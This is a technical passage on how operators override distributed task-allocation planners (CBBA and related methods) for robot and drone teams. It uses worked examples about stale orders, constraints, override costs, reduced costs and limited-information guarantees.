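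A forced assignment can leave a task undone if only some of the vehicles receive their instructions. Suppose B and C are told to stay off task 3, but A never receives the instruction to take it. A wins task 1 as before, C takes task 2, and B has nothing it can win, so no vehicle does task 3. It would be safer to confirm that A has accepted the task before barring the others.

Duplicate and missing assignments also occur when no operator has given an order. In simulations without an operator, Lott and Honary had four robots divide ten targets in 100 different layouts, using the asynchronous version of CBBA. When every message arrived, the robots found a complete plan without conflicts in all 100 cases and kept it in 98. When half the messages were lost, they found such a plan in 35 cases and kept it in 9. On a network that loses this many messages, an operator who sees two robots heading for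 the same target cannot tell whether an order was lost or the planner failed on its own.

More frequent replanning may not compensate for a slow network. Southern (2010), in *Human-Guided Management of Collaborating Unmanned Vehicles in Degraded Communication Environments*, ran OPS-USERS with a simulated operator, modeled on people from an earlier experiment, and varied both the message delays and the links between vehicles. Search performance declined little, but the vehicles got worse at tracking targets and destroying hostile ones as delays grew, especially when they had few links. Southern found no evidence that more frequent replanning made up for these losses, though the study did not isolate the effect of individual orders.

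Other designs have the vehicle limit the damage. In one of the planners in *Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation*, a robot on its way to a task keeps checking that it is still the winner according to the latest information, and stops and bids again if it is not. Under this rule, A would turn back, but only once it heard of B's 11. *CC-OPI* (2026) presents a planner for drone swarms whose network may stay divided for the whole mission. It gives records version numbers that only increase, so that stale information cannot lead to deadlock. Operator orders could carry such numbers too, and a vehicle that received two orders in the wrong sequence could use them to determine which one to follow.

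### Orders that outlast their reason

An order can also remain in force too long. Guillet and colleagues note that the last operator bid remains active if the robots lose contact with the operator, because no robot has the priority to replace it. If engineers make the building safe an hour after the operator chose B, and the operator is out of range by then, the team still waits for B even though A is next to the building with the supplies.

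Restoring contact does not fully solve this, because the published rules contain no way to cancel an order. The priority stored for a pair can only increase, and the merging rule ignores a zero bid. At best, the operator can replace 11 with another number. To undo the order's effect, the operator would have to keep sending the bid that B would have placed without it. Removing a restriction in max-sum is simpler, because the program only has to restore the deleted links.

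The timestamp on a bid does not show how old the operator's order is. In the asynchronous version of CBBA, a vehicle that holds a task and receives a lower competing bid renews the timestamp on its own bid to confirm that the bid still stands. If designers combined this version with bid intercession, B would put new timestamps on its bid even if the operator had given the order an hour ago. To spot an outdated order, the team would need to store when the operator issued and last confirmed it, separately from the time of the bid.

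Guillet and colleagues mention conditional bids as a possible refinement but do not develop them. Participants in the max-sum study asked for something similar. One wanted to tell the planner in advance what to do if a particular drone dropped out. The simplest condition is an expiry time, and the right length depends on why the operator gave the order. An order to track a vehicle last seen at a crossroads is useless after a few minutes, but an order to keep a heavy robot out of an unstable building should stay in force through a loss of contact, because the robots cannot detect whether the building has become safe.

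## Expressing constraints the planner does not model

When an operator forces an assignment, the planner receives the decision but not the reason for it. In the earthquake scenario of Guillet and colleagues, the operator wants to keep ground robot A from making the delivery, because the unstable building may not bear the robot's weight and a power line has fallen across A's route. Both reasons may apply to other ground robots, and neither favors drone B over drone C. If the operator simply assigns the delivery to B, the planner has none of this information. If B then breaks down and the team reopens the bidding, A wins the delivery with a bid of 10 against C's 8 and heads for the building.

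Operators can often avoid this by entering a constraint closer to their reason for the change, such as a ban on ground robots, an obstacle on the map or a rule that one task must wait for another. Some of these constraints fit easily into CBBA, but others can stop the vehicles from ever agreeing on a plan.

### Excluding a class of vehicles

Guillet and colleagues suggest multiplying both drones' bids by ten, which makes B next in line if C, the winner, fails. They also mention scaling down the ground robots' bids, but don't do so in their example. Scaling down would interfere less with the drones' other work. Suppose C also bids 9 on another task. With its true bid of 8 on the delivery, C picks the other task first and adds the delivery if it has room. With a bid of 80, it picks the delivery first, and the other task may go to another vehicle or to none.

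The operator can also use CBBA's compatibility matrix to bar vehicles from the delivery. The table compares these choices and adds a second ground robot, D, which joins the team late and bids 12.

| What the operator enters | Winner at first | If that drone fails | If both drones fail | If D joins while the drones still work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bid of 11 for B | B | A | A | D |
| Both drones' bids times ten | C | B | A | C |
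| A's bid divided by ten | C | B | A | D |
| A ban on A | C | B | No vehicle | D |
| A ban on all ground robots | C | B | No vehicle | C |

Only the ban on all ground robots keeps them out in every case. It covers D only if the correct entry is added to the matrix when D joins. Whitten and colleagues give each task a requirement and each vehicle a set of capabilities, and the matrix records which vehicles qualify. A control station could therefore add the requirement "light enough for a damaged floor" to the delivery and check D against it automatically.

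If the operator knows that A would almost certainly bring the building down, a ban is better than a change to the bids, because leaving the delivery undone is better than sending A. If the risk is small and the survivors urgently need the supplies, A may be an acceptable last resort, and raising the drones' bids keeps it available.

"No ground robots" is a conclusion drawn from two separate facts. The building's instability affects every task inside it, so the weight requirement should apply to all of them. Otherwise A could win the next task there, such as carrying in water. The power line affects the road. Banning ground robots from the delivery doesn't stop A from driving into the line on its way to a different site, but marking the line as an obstacle on the map changes A's route and therefore its bids on every task beyond that point. The two facts may also stop being true at different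 times, since a repair crew might clear the line within an hour while the building stays dangerous for weeks.

Guillet and colleagues tested the group version of their method in simulation. Robots visited 50 sites, many of which turned out to need a second job that only robots with a particular skill could do. The simulated operator could foresee some of these jobs. It raised the bids of every robot with the right skills and let the auction choose among them. When the operator did this for every task, the total delay between the discovery and completion of tasks fell by 23.6% to 30% in three of the four mission types. In the fourth, where 39 sites needed one skill and only one site needed the other, ordinary CBBA had 17.2% less total delay. Guillet and colleagues attribute this to robots standing idle while those with the scarce skill did most of the work. An operator who excludes a class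 of vehicles should therefore check how many remain. The simulated operator's information was always correct, so the test does not show what happens when an operator excludes a class by mistake.

### Changing values and weights

Changing the delivery's value does not help in this scenario. If every vehicle's bid rises or falls by the same amount, A stays two points ahead of C.

Changing the weights of the score doesn't help either. Designers often build the score from several weighted terms, such as area searched and fuel used, and new weights only change how much each existing term counts. In the earthquake scenario, proximity is the only term. With a weight of $w$, the bids are $10w$, $8w$ and $6w$, so A wins for every positive $w$, whatever the danger of collapse.

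Reweighting suits an operator who disagrees with that balance, for instance because tracking known targets now matters more than searching for new ones. A control station could let the operator choose one quantity for the planner to maximize, or combine several with equal weights.

New weights apply to the whole mission, and they can also undermine CBBA's agreement, because an operator who starts to weight fuel can turn a score with diminishing marginal gain into one without it. In the earlier example of a score with a fuel penalty, a vehicle's bid on the farther of two tasks rises from 58 to 95 once it holds the nearer one. If the operator doubles the weight on fuel, the bid rises from 16 to 90. With no weight on fuel, it stays at 100.

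### Rules that CBBA can absorb

CBBA can handle a new rule if a vehicle can check it by looking only at its own path, and if the rule never makes a bid rise because the vehicle has taken on other tasks. A ban on one vehicle and a weight requirement both meet these conditions. The rule "deliver only after someone has inspected the stairwell" fails the first condition if different vehicles do the two tasks.

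A bonus for doing two tasks together can fail the second test even when one vehicle does both. Suppose engineers want photographs of the building's north and south walls, each worth 3 points. Matching images from one camera would let them measure how far the building leans, so the operator raises the second photograph's value to 9 points if the same drone takes both. Drones B and C are the only bidders, and travel does not affect the score. One drone photographing both walls would earn 12 points, while two drones photographing one wall each would earn 6 in total.

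B happens to start with the north wall and C with the south wall. B bids 3 for the north wall and then, because it now holds one wall, bids 9 for the south. C bids 3 for the south wall and 9 for the north. When they exchange messages, each drone loses the first task in its bundle and must also drop the second, even though it made the higher bid for that task.

| Exchange | B's bids | C's bids | Result |
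|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | North 3, then south 9 | South 3, then north 9 | Each loses its first wall and drops both |
| 2 | South 3 | North 3 | No conflict; each learns that the other's bid is now only 3 |
| 3 | South 3, then north 9 | North 3, then south 9 | Each loses its first wall and drops both |
| 4 | North 3 | South 3 | No conflict; each learns that the other's bid is now only 3 |

After the first exchange, B's record still shows C's bid of 9 on the north wall, so B can win only the south wall. Likewise, C can win only the north wall. The second exchange replaces the old bids of 9 with bids of 3, so each drone can now use its bonus to outbid the other. After the fourth exchange, both drones are back where they started. The plan is free of conflicts after every second exchange but never stays that way.

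The cycle appears only because the drones start with different walls. If both started with the north wall, their bids would be identical, and a fixed tie-breaker favoring B would give B both tasks. A designer who tests the bonus when both drones start with the same wall would therefore miss the cycle.

Bid warping, the cap that Johnson and colleagues put on announced bids, stops this cycle. Each drone still scores the second wall at 9 but announces a bid of only 3. All announced bids are now equal, so the same tie-breaker gives both walls to B for the full 12 points.

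The outcome is worse if a third drone, E, can reach only the south wall and bids 5 for it because E has a better camera. E outbids B, which announced 3 even though the wall is worth 9 to it. The team earns 3 points from B and 5 from E, for a total of 8. The cap lets the drones agree, but it keeps B's bid from reflecting the bonus that the operator wanted the planner to include.

### Coupled-constraint CBBA

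Whitten and colleagues developed coupled-constraint CBBA to handle rules that connect one task to another. It groups tasks that share such rules and gives each group two matrices. The dependency matrix $D$ records which tasks need or exclude each other, and the timing matrix $T$ records how far apart in time they may start.

Take the rule that a delivery must wait for a stairwell inspection lasting 120 seconds. With the inspection as task 1 and the delivery as task 2, the tables are

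$$D = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad T = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -120 \\ \infty & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The 1 in the top row of $D$ means that task 2 depends on task 1. Task $q$ may start at most $T_{qu}$ seconds after task $u$ starts, so the value of −120 requires the inspection to start at least 120 seconds before the delivery.

The delivery depends on the inspection, but the inspection is useful by itself. In this case the vehicles use what Whitten and colleagues call a pessimistic bidding strategy, in which a vehicle may bid on the delivery only if its records show a winner for the inspection. It also needs that winner's planned start time, so the vehicles exchange start times along with their bids. If the inspection later loses its winner, the vehicle holding the delivery drops it and every task added after it.

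This rule ensures that the inspection comes before the delivery, but the delivery could go ahead even if the inspecting drone found the stairs broken. An operator who wants to wait for the inspection result has to leave the delivery out of the plan and add it afterwards.

Two tasks may also be useless without each other. Suppose a drone inside the building can receive commands only while another drone outside relays the signal. If each vehicle waited for the other task to find a winner, neither would ever bid. For such pairs, Whitten and colleagues use an optimistic strategy:

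1. A vehicle may bid on one of the tasks even though the other has no winner yet.
2. It counts the rounds that pass while the partner task stays unassigned.
3. If the count reaches a set limit, the vehicle drops the task and uses up one of its attempts.
4. Once it has no attempts left, it may bid only if the partner task already has a winner.

If a task needs several partners, a vehicle gets a separate and usually larger allowance of attempts when at least one partner is already in place. A short wait for partners discourages vehicles from trying joint tasks, while a long one delays agreement. Every capable vehicle may also use up its attempts while the others are busy. No vehicle can then make the first bid, so the task stays unassigned until someone resets the counters, even if a suitable partner has become free.

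Start times can still clash because several vehicles may choose theirs in the same round. If only one task depends on the other, its vehicle gives way. If each depends on the other, the vehicle that planned to arrive earlier in its task's time window gives way. Whitten and colleagues assume that scores fall with time, so the later vehicle would have planned to arrive sooner if it could.

When two tasks exclude each other, a vehicle may bid on one only if it can beat the winning bid on the other. Whitten and colleagues combine exclusion with mutual dependency to handle bonuses like the one for the two walls. Their example is a target that two aircraft can track much better than one. They split the value of tracking it jointly equally between two tasks that require each other, and add a third task, for a single aircraft, that excludes the other two.

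For the walls, this would mean two paired tasks worth 6 points each and single-photograph tasks worth 3. A drone bids 6 on a paired task whether or not it holds the other one, so the bids no longer rise. However, two drones could now split the pair, and the planner would still score it at 12 points. If the images must come from one camera, a single task worth 12, "photograph both walls", is safer.

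An equal split can also fail if one photograph is worth much more than the other. Suppose the north wall is worth 7 alone, the south wall 1, and the pair 12. A bid of 7 for the north wall alone beats each half of the pair, which is worth 6, so the team takes two separate photographs for 8 points instead of the pair for 12. Splitting the pair's value into 8 and 4 would prevent this, because a bid of 7 cannot beat the 8.

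Whitten and colleagues compared the two algorithms in simulated missions with 16 aircraft. An attack required an armed aircraft and a sensor aircraft to arrive within 20 seconds of each other, and a third aircraft could assess the damage afterwards. Ordinary CBBA could not represent the link between the two arrivals, so the researchers gave it fixed 20-second time windows. Only tasks that satisfied every constraint counted toward the score.

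Ordinary CBBA's score leveled off beyond about ten groups of linked tasks, while the extended version's kept rising. Both assigned roughly the same number of tasks, but a growing share of ordinary CBBA's assignments broke a rule. For example, a sensor aircraft might be assigned its half of an attack when no armed aircraft had bid for the other half. The extended version needed more computation and more messages, and took up to 40 seconds to plan 75 tasks on a single processor. In these missions, the rules were in place from the start. An operator who adds a rule during a mission also has to get the new tables to every vehicle, which the simulations did not test.

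### Requests that software translates

Few operators could fill in a dependency matrix during a rescue. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *HECTOR*, present a system that accepts requests by voice, text or template and turns new missions into temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "eventually" and "until". The inspection rule could be written as

$$\neg\,\text{deliver} \;\; \mathsf{U} \;\; \text{inspect},$$

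which means that no delivery takes place until an inspection does. The planner considers only plans that satisfy the formula. Operators can also cancel missions, change deadlines and priorities, and assign particular robots to a mission.

HECTOR uses a central search rather than an auction to assign tasks to teams, and an optimization program then chooses the robots for each team. The program represents each possible choice by a variable that is either 0 or 1, so the operator can lock or forbid an assignment without having to beat other bids. In a simulation with 80 robots, replanning took 0.36 seconds on average. But none of the four kinds of request lets the operator state that a building is unstable, so the operator still has to work out which robots this rules out and enter the result. Robots also finish any task they have begun, even if the operator cancels the mission. This avoids disruption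 in most cases, but it would be the wrong rule for a heavy robot that had just entered the building.

An operator can report some facts directly to OATH, a planner built around a language model and presented in *Adaptive Obstacle-Aware Task Assignment and Planning for Heterogeneous Robot Teaming* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2025). The model classifies each instruction as a new task, a new obstacle or a change of priority, then extracts details such as coordinates and passes them to a conventional planner. If the operator reports a wall, the planner removes the affected points from its map and works out new routes, so the operator doesn't need to say which robots should turn back.

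The fallen power line fits this format fairly well, although a drone may be able to fly over an obstacle that stops a ground robot. OATH can hold different maps for different robots, but the obstacle reports Li and colleagues describe contain only a location. The unstable building fits none of the three types. Reporting it as an obstacle could also keep the drones out, and the survivors would then get no supplies.

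Translation also adds a source of error. Li and colleagues tested the language model on 90 instructions, some of them deliberately vague, and it identified the type of instruction correctly in 83. In five of the seven errors, it mistook a new task for an obstacle. One of these instructions mentioned only a "new situation" at a location that needed attention. A planner acting on such an error would close the part of the map where the operator wanted a robot to go. According to Li and colleagues, the system asks for clarification when an instruction is ambiguous. The test covered only the type of instruction, so it doesn't show how often the model got a location or a robot wrong. A station could reduce the risk of translation errors by displaying the translated rule, with the vehicles and places it affects, before the planner uses it.

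### Signs of a wrongly entered constraint

A constraint is probably too narrow if the planner keeps producing plans with the same problem. For example, an operator may want to keep heavy robots out of an unstable building. The operator assigns a delivery there to robot B, but when B fails, the planner reassigns it to A, which is heavy. The operator bars A from the delivery, and the planner chooses ground robot D, which is also heavy. The operator then bars D, and the planner gives A a different task in the same building. Instead of adding a fourth override, the operator should enter a weight requirement for the building. Software may be able to infer the missing constraint from a record of past overrides.

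A station can check for this problem before the operator confirms an order. If the station runs its own copy of the planner, as in the experiment by Cummings and colleagues, it could remove B from the copy and show which vehicle would take over the delivery. If that vehicle is A, the operator learns while B is still flying that the order leaves out part of the reason for it.

A constraint may instead be too broad or contradict another, so that no plan satisfies all of them. HECTOR detects this and reports the kind of constraint and the missions or robots involved. In the simulation by Wang and colleagues, the operator raised one task's priority but also assigned ten robots of a certain type to a different task, which left too few of that type for the first. The system displayed the conflict and prompted the operator to choose between the two requests. The operator kept the higher priority.

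CBBA gives no such warning. If the operator has barred every vehicle from a task, they all bid zero and the task stays unassigned, as it would if the vehicles were busy with more valuable work. The station can tell these cases apart by checking whether the compatibility matrix still allows any vehicle to do the task.

Contradictory timing rules are also easy to detect. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the start times of two tasks, the timing matrix requires

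$$s_1 - s_2 \le T_{12} \quad \text{and} \quad s_2 - s_1 \le T_{21}.$$

Adding the two inequalities gives $0 \le T_{12} + T_{21}$. If one operator requires the inspection to start 120 seconds before the delivery and another requires the reverse, the sum is −240, and no schedule can satisfy both. The same test works for longer loops of tasks, so a station can run it before sending the rules to the vehicles.

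There may be no feasible plan even when no one has made a mistake. If both drones have failed and only ground robots are left, a ban on heavy vehicles correctly rules out all of them for the delivery. The operator then has to decide whether to wait for another drone or accept the risk to the building.

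## Working out what a forced assignment costs

Before confirming a forced assignment, an operator may want to know how much it would lower the planner's score. The override cost is the drop in score that an override causes, measured against a stated comparison plan. It includes only factors that the score measures, so in the earthquake scenario it includes drone B's longer trip but not the danger of sending ground robot A into the building.

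A control station with its own copy of the planner can work out the cost in five steps:

1. Choose a comparison plan and score it with current data.
2. Fix the forced pair, keeping any earlier orders in force.
3. Run the planner on the vehicles and tasks that remain.
4. Add the forced pair's own score to the result.
5. Subtract this total from the score of the comparison plan.

The fourth step needs care if the operator gave the order through bid intercession. B's own bid on the delivery was 6, but the team's record shows the operator's 11. A station that added up the winning bids would report a gain of one point over A's 10, although the change loses four.

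### Four overrides and two comparison plans

In the three-vehicle example, A scores 10, 9 and 2 on tasks 1, 2 and 3, B scores 9, 1 and 4, and C scores 3, 5 and 8. CBBA's current plan earns 19 points out of a possible 26. The table shows the result of each of four overrides when the planner reassigns the remaining vehicles by its usual greedy method.

| Override | Resulting plan | Score | Cost against the current plan | Cost against the best plan |
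|---|---|---|---|---|
| B to task 1 | A2, B1, C3 | 26 | −7 (a gain) | 0 |
| C to task 2 | A1, B3, C2 | 19 | 0 | 7 |
| A to task 3 | A3, B1, C2 | 16 | 3 | 10 |
| A to task 3 and C to task 1 | A3, B2, C1 | 6 | 13 | 20 |

Forcing B to task 1 improves the plan by the planner's own measure. Because A can no longer take task 1, it takes task 2 for 9 points, and the result is the best plan, which the greedy method had missed.

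The two cost columns always differ by 7 because the planner's current plan scores 7 points less than the best plan. The cost against the current plan is what the operator gives up by confirming the order. The cost against the best plan also includes points the planner had already lost, so attributing all of it to the operator would be unfair. However, sending C to task 2 has a cost of 0 against the current plan, which could suggest that no better plan exists, when one worth 7 more points does. A station should therefore name the comparison plan next to the number.

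The best plan is easy to compute if each vehicle does one task, but usually impractical to compute if vehicles hold long bundles. The station can still calculate an upper limit on the best plan's score. Under diminishing marginal gain, no plan can score more than the sum, over all tasks, of the highest bid from any vehicle with an empty path. Here the limit is 10 + 9 + 8 = 27, so the plan that sends A to task 3 scores at most 11 points less than the best plan.

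### What remains of the 50% guarantee

The plan with two forced pairs scores 6 of a possible 26 points, or 23%. It can fall below the 50% guarantee because the guarantee applies only to the part of the problem that the operator left open, and here the planner chose only one of the three pairs.

Let $c_f$ be the score of the forced pair and $R$ the best score that the remaining vehicles can earn on the remaining tasks. The best plan that contains the forced pair then scores $P_f = c_f + R$. The greedy method earns at least $R/2$ on the rest, so the whole plan's score $S_f$ satisfies

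$$S_f \ge c_f + \tfrac{1}{2}R = \tfrac{1}{2}P_f + \tfrac{1}{2}c_f.$$

This means the plan scores at least half as much as the best plan containing the forced pair, plus half of that pair's own value. For example, if A must do task 3, $c_f$ is 2 and $R$ is 14, so the plan is guaranteed at least 9 points. It actually scores 16. The same inequality holds when vehicles can take any number of tasks, provided that gains diminish and an extra task never lowers a vehicle's score. In that case, the planner starts with the forced task already in the vehicle's path.

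However, $P_f$ may be far below the score $O$ of the best plan without the order. To connect the two when each vehicle does one task, take the original best plan and remove every pair that uses the forced vehicle or the forced task. There are at most two such pairs, and $d_f$ is their combined score. The pairs left over form a valid plan for the remaining vehicles and tasks, so $R \ge O - d_f$, and therefore

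$$S_f \ge c_f + \tfrac{1}{2}(O - d_f) = \tfrac{1}{2}O + \left(c_f - \tfrac{1}{2}d_f\right).$$

The original 50% floor is still guaranteed if the forced pair is worth at least half as much as the pairs it displaces. Forcing B with task 1 raises the floor from 13 to 17.5 points, because that pair is already in the best plan and displaces no others. Forcing A with task 3 displaces A with task 2 and C with task 3, which are worth 17 points together. The floor falls to 2 + 4.5 = 6.5 points, although the actual plan scores much higher.

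With several orders, $c_f$ and $d_f$ become totals over all the forced and displaced pairs. Sending A to task 3 and C to task 1 displaces the entire best plan, so only the 5 points from the forced pairs are guaranteed. A single order displaces at most two pairs and usually does little harm to a large team, unless the displaced pairs account for most of the mission's value.

### Several orders at once

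The combined effect of several overrides on the score is not the sum of their separate effects. Sending B to task 1 raises the score 7 points above the current plan's, and sending C to task 2 leaves it unchanged. If the operator gives both orders, A has to do task 3 and the score falls to 16, 3 points below the current plan's. Sending A to task 3 or C to task 1 alone lowers the score by 3 points, but giving both orders lowers it by 13.

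How many points the latest order gains or loses also depends on the orders before it. Moving C to task 2 loses no points by itself, but loses 10 once B has task 1. Moving B to task 1 gains 7 points by itself, but loses 3 once C has task 2.

A station should therefore calculate how many points all the active orders together lose the team, then remove each order in turn to see how many points the team would recover. Here, withdrawing C's order would recover 10 points and withdrawing B's would recover 3. Removing each of ten orders in turn takes ten runs, while testing every combination would take 1,024. This method can miss cases where the team recovers points only if the operator withdraws two orders together.

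### Reduced costs

To show how much each possible forced assignment would worsen the plan's total score before the operator chooses one, a station would need a separate run for each vehicle-task pair. In the linear assignment problem, each vehicle does one task and its score for that task does not depend on what the others do. An exact solution of this problem also gives, without those extra runs, a lower bound on how much forcing each pair would worsen the total, known as the pair's reduced cost.

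The solution method gives every vehicle $i$ a price $u_i$ and every task $j$ a price $v_j$. The two prices must add up to at least the pair's score $c_{ij}$, and the method makes the sum of all prices as small as possible. That sum then equals the best plan's score, here 26. The reduced cost is the slack in each pair:

$$r_{ij} = u_i + v_j - c_{ij} \ge 0.$$

A complete plan uses each vehicle and each task once, so its score is 26 minus the sum of its pairs' reduced costs. Any plan that contains a given pair therefore falls short of the best plan's score by at least that pair's reduced cost.

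The difficulty is that several sets of prices may be equally valid. The table lists three such sets for the example by their prices for tasks 1, 2 and 3. A vehicle's price is its score in the best plan minus the price of its task.

| Forced pair | Task prices 8, 0, 3 | Task prices 1, 0, 3 | Task prices 5, 4, 0 | Exact cost against the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to task 1 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
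| A to task 3 | 10 | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| B to task 2 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| B to task 3 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| C to task 1 | 10 | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| C to task 2 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 |

The first set of prices gives a cost of 0 for sending C to task 2, but the exact cost is 7. *Arc-consistency with linear programming reduced costs* (Claus, Cambazard and colleagues, 2022) proves that for every pair some set of optimal prices gives the exact cost, and that covering all pairs never takes more sets than there are vehicles. Each set in the table is exact for one vehicle: the first for A, the second for B and the third for C. The highest of a pair's three reduced costs is therefore its exact cost.

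Adding reduced costs from the same set gives a lower bound on the combined cost of several orders. With the first set, A to task 3 and C to task 1 give 10 + 10 = 20, which happens to be exact. Adding the exact costs from the last column can give the wrong total. For A to task 3 and C to task 2, they add up to 17 points, but the plan that contains both orders is only 10 points short of the best.

Another method finds the exact loss by following the chain of moves that an order sets off. If the operator moves A from task 2 to task 3 in the best plan, A loses 7 points and C is left without a task. C can take task 2 for a loss of 3, which makes the total 10. Or C can take task 1 for a loss of 5 and displace B to task 2 for a loss of 8, which makes the total 20. The order's exact loss is the smaller total, 10 points.

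*Efficient Implementation of the Global Cardinality Constraint with Costs* (Schmied and Regin, 2025) finds such chains as shortest paths through a graph of possible moves. In its example, seven workers share five tasks, and the best plan takes 7 units of time, within a limit of 11. Assigning the worker Peter to task B raises the total to at least 12, so the program rules out that pair. Assigning Julia to task E leaves the total at 7.

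Searching for every shortest path can be too slow for large problems. Schmied and Regin therefore pick a few points in the graph as landmarks, then add the distance from the start of a path to a landmark and the distance from that landmark to the end. This detour can't be shorter than the direct path, so the sum is an upper bound on the cost. If the bound is within the limit, the program can accept the pair without computing the exact cost. A station could use reduced costs and landmarks together to give the operator a range for the cost.

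Both methods measure cost against the best plan and assume that the other vehicles will also end up in the best arrangement, which CBBA may not find. If the operator forces C to task 3, the exact cost is 0 because that pair is in the best plan, but the greedy method still gives task 1 to A and ends up at 19.

### Estimates from a local run

The estimate is quicker if most vehicles keep their tasks. Buckman and colleagues describe a version of CBBA in which the vehicles bid only on a new task and fit it into their existing paths. They reach agreement in on the order of $D$ rounds, where $D$ is the network diameter, compared with $N_t D$ for a full run. But a vehicle that is already full can't bid, even if it would be the best choice after dropping another task.

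This restriction can greatly overstate how many points an order loses. Suppose A must do task 3 and the station tests the change with a local run. C loses task 3 to A, and B keeps task 2. Only C is free to take A's old task 1, for 3 points. The plan then earns 6 points, 13 fewer than the current plan. A full run also lets B move to task 1 and C to task 2, which reduces the loss to 3 points. The local run's figure is correct if the operator intends to hold the other vehicles in place.

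Estimates based on recorded bids are unreliable when bundles are long, because each bid depends on the tasks the vehicle already held when it made the bid. Suppose a drone bid 60 for site P and then 30 for site Q, which would have been worth 50 by itself. If the operator gives P to another drone, the first drone's score falls from 90 to 50, a loss of 40 rather than the recorded 60. Its score would fall by 30 if it lost only Q, and by 90 if it lost both sites, which is more than the 70 obtained by adding the separate losses.

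If gains do not diminish, the error is in the opposite direction. In the earlier example with a fuel penalty, the vehicle's two tasks earned 60 and 95 points, but the second is worth only 58 without the first. Removing the first task therefore lowers the total from 155 to 58, a loss of 97 points rather than 60. Bid warping further hides this loss because the vehicle announces a bid of 60 for each task.

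The station should also enter the test order in the same form as the real one, because the form can change the vehicle's path and later bids. If the station puts the forced task into an empty path, the vehicle selects its other tasks around that one. If the operator only bars the other vehicles from the task, the chosen vehicle may add it after several others.

Old scores can even make a loss look like a gain. Suppose A has been driving toward task 1 since the vehicles agreed on the plan. Its score for task 1 has risen from 10 to 14, and its score for task 2 has fallen from 9 to 5. The current plan is now worth 23 points, and sending B to task 1 would make it worth 22. With the old scores, the station would report a gain of 7, although the order would lose 1 point. If the station updated only the scores for the plan with the override, it would compare 22 with the current plan's old total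 of 19 and still report a gain of 3.

### Vehicles that plan without seeing the order

All these calculations assume that the other vehicles learn of the order and plan around it. If C is ordered to task 2 and B learns of it, B moves to task 3 and the team still earns 19 points. If B doesn't learn of it, both go to task 2 and no vehicle does task 3. If task 2 is counted once, at C's score of 5, the team then earns 15 points, 4 fewer than if B had known.

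Research on distributed submodular maximization deals with this problem in general form. Gharesifard and Smith (2017), in *Distributed Submodular Maximization with Limited Information*, consider $n$ vehicles that choose in turn. Each picks the option that adds most to the team's score, given the earlier choices it can see. If $\omega$ is the size of the largest group in which every vehicle sees all the earlier choices of the others, the team earns at least

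$$\frac{1}{n - \omega + 2}$$

of the best score. With full information, $\omega = n$ and the floor is one half. Removing a single link lowers it to one third, because the vehicle outside the group might contribute more than all the others combined. If no vehicle sees any other, the floor is $1/n$.

Related work studies plans in which no vehicle would gain by changing its own choice. *The Cost of Denied Observation in Multiagent Submodular Optimization* (Grimsman, Seaton and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with five vehicles. Each can choose its own resource or a sixth one that all of them can reach, and a resource counts once however many vehicles choose it. The best plan is worth 20, and the worst plan in which no vehicle would gain by switching is worth 17. That worst case falls to 15 if three of the vehicles can't see the others' choices, and to 12 if the others can't see theirs either.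 If those three can do nothing, it falls to 6.

Grimsman and colleagues prove that when $k$ vehicles cannot see the others, the team still achieves at least $1/(2+k)$ of the best score, or $1/n$ if that is higher. This guarantee rises to $1/(1+k)$ if every vehicle maximizes what it adds to the team's score and the rest can still see at least one of the $k$. If a vehicle has to do nothing, no positive fraction is guaranteed, because that vehicle may have been the only one able to do the valuable work.

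An operator's order can be as damaging as forced inaction, because it can send a vehicle to a worthless task. A vehicle that only lacks information about the others still picks the option that scores best by its own calculation. The floors of $1/(2+k)$ and $1/(1+k)$ therefore cover this lack of information, but they don't limit how much value the order itself can lose. They apply to CBBA only by analogy, since its vehicles bid against one another until they agree.

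Changing what each vehicle maximizes would not solve the problem. *Deriving the Pure Price of Anarchy for Networked Resource Allocation Games* (2026) considers allocation problems in which covering something twice earns nothing extra. If at least one vehicle cannot see the others but they can see it, no other rule gives a better worst-case guarantee than having each vehicle maximize its own contribution to the team.

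These floors describe the worst case, and typical losses can be much smaller. *The Price of Anarchy is Fragile in Single-Selection Coverage Games* (2021) finds that the worst case is fragile and suggests that algorithms could exploit this to perform well despite poor communication. In *Toward Understanding the Value of Anarchy* (2026), simulated agents took turns choosing their best response to the choices they could see. They did unexpectedly well even when they had to treat unseen agents as inactive, but in some problems they never settled on a plan.

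A station can estimate the loss for a particular order, rather than rely on a general lower bound, by running the what-if test once with every vehicle informed and again with one vehicle kept on its old plan. For C's move to task 2, the plan scores 19 points when every vehicle is informed and 15 when B keeps its old plan, so the operator knows before sending the order that B in particular has to receive it.

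## Repairing the rest of the plan without reshuffling every vehicle

An order to one vehicle usually changes the work of others. When the operator in the three-vehicle example sends A to task 3, the 16-point plan gives all three vehicles new tasks. Keeping B on task 2 changes only the tasks of A and C, but the team earns 6 points.

Designers can choose how much of the plan the vehicles reopen after an operator's order, but some of it reopens regardless because of how CBBA calculates bids.

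### How one edit spreads

A vehicle that loses a task in CBBA also releases every task it won later, because it calculated those bids on the assumption that it would do the lost one. Bertuccelli, Choi and colleagues (2009) point out in *Real-Time Multi-UAV Task Assignment in Dynamic and Uncertain Environments* that if the vehicle kept the later tasks, it would base its next decisions on wrong scores.

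Suppose drone F photographs flooded districts and earns points for each piece of ground only once. District X overlaps Y, Z and V, so those three are worth less to F while it is assigned X.

| District | F's bid while it holds X | F's bid without X |
|---|---|---|
| W | 40 | 40 |
| Y | 20 | 28 |
| Z | 10 | 15 |
| V | 9 | 14 |

F can hold four tasks. It won W first, then X for 30 points, Y for 20 and Z for 10, which makes 100 in total. Drone H holds V with a bid of 12. The operator now gives X to drone G, which has room for it, and the change spreads as follows:

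1. F drops X, and with it Y and Z. It keeps W, which it won before X.
2. F computes its bids again and takes Y for 28 points and Z for 15.
3. F still has one free place. Its bid on V has risen from 9 to 14, so it outbids H.
4. H drops V and every task it won after V, then rebuilds its own bundle.

F ends with 97 points, only 3 fewer than before. If it had kept its old bid of 20 on Y, a drone bidding 25 could have taken that district, even though Y is now worth 28 to F. The release therefore protects the score, but it also changed H's work, although the operator's order did not mention H.

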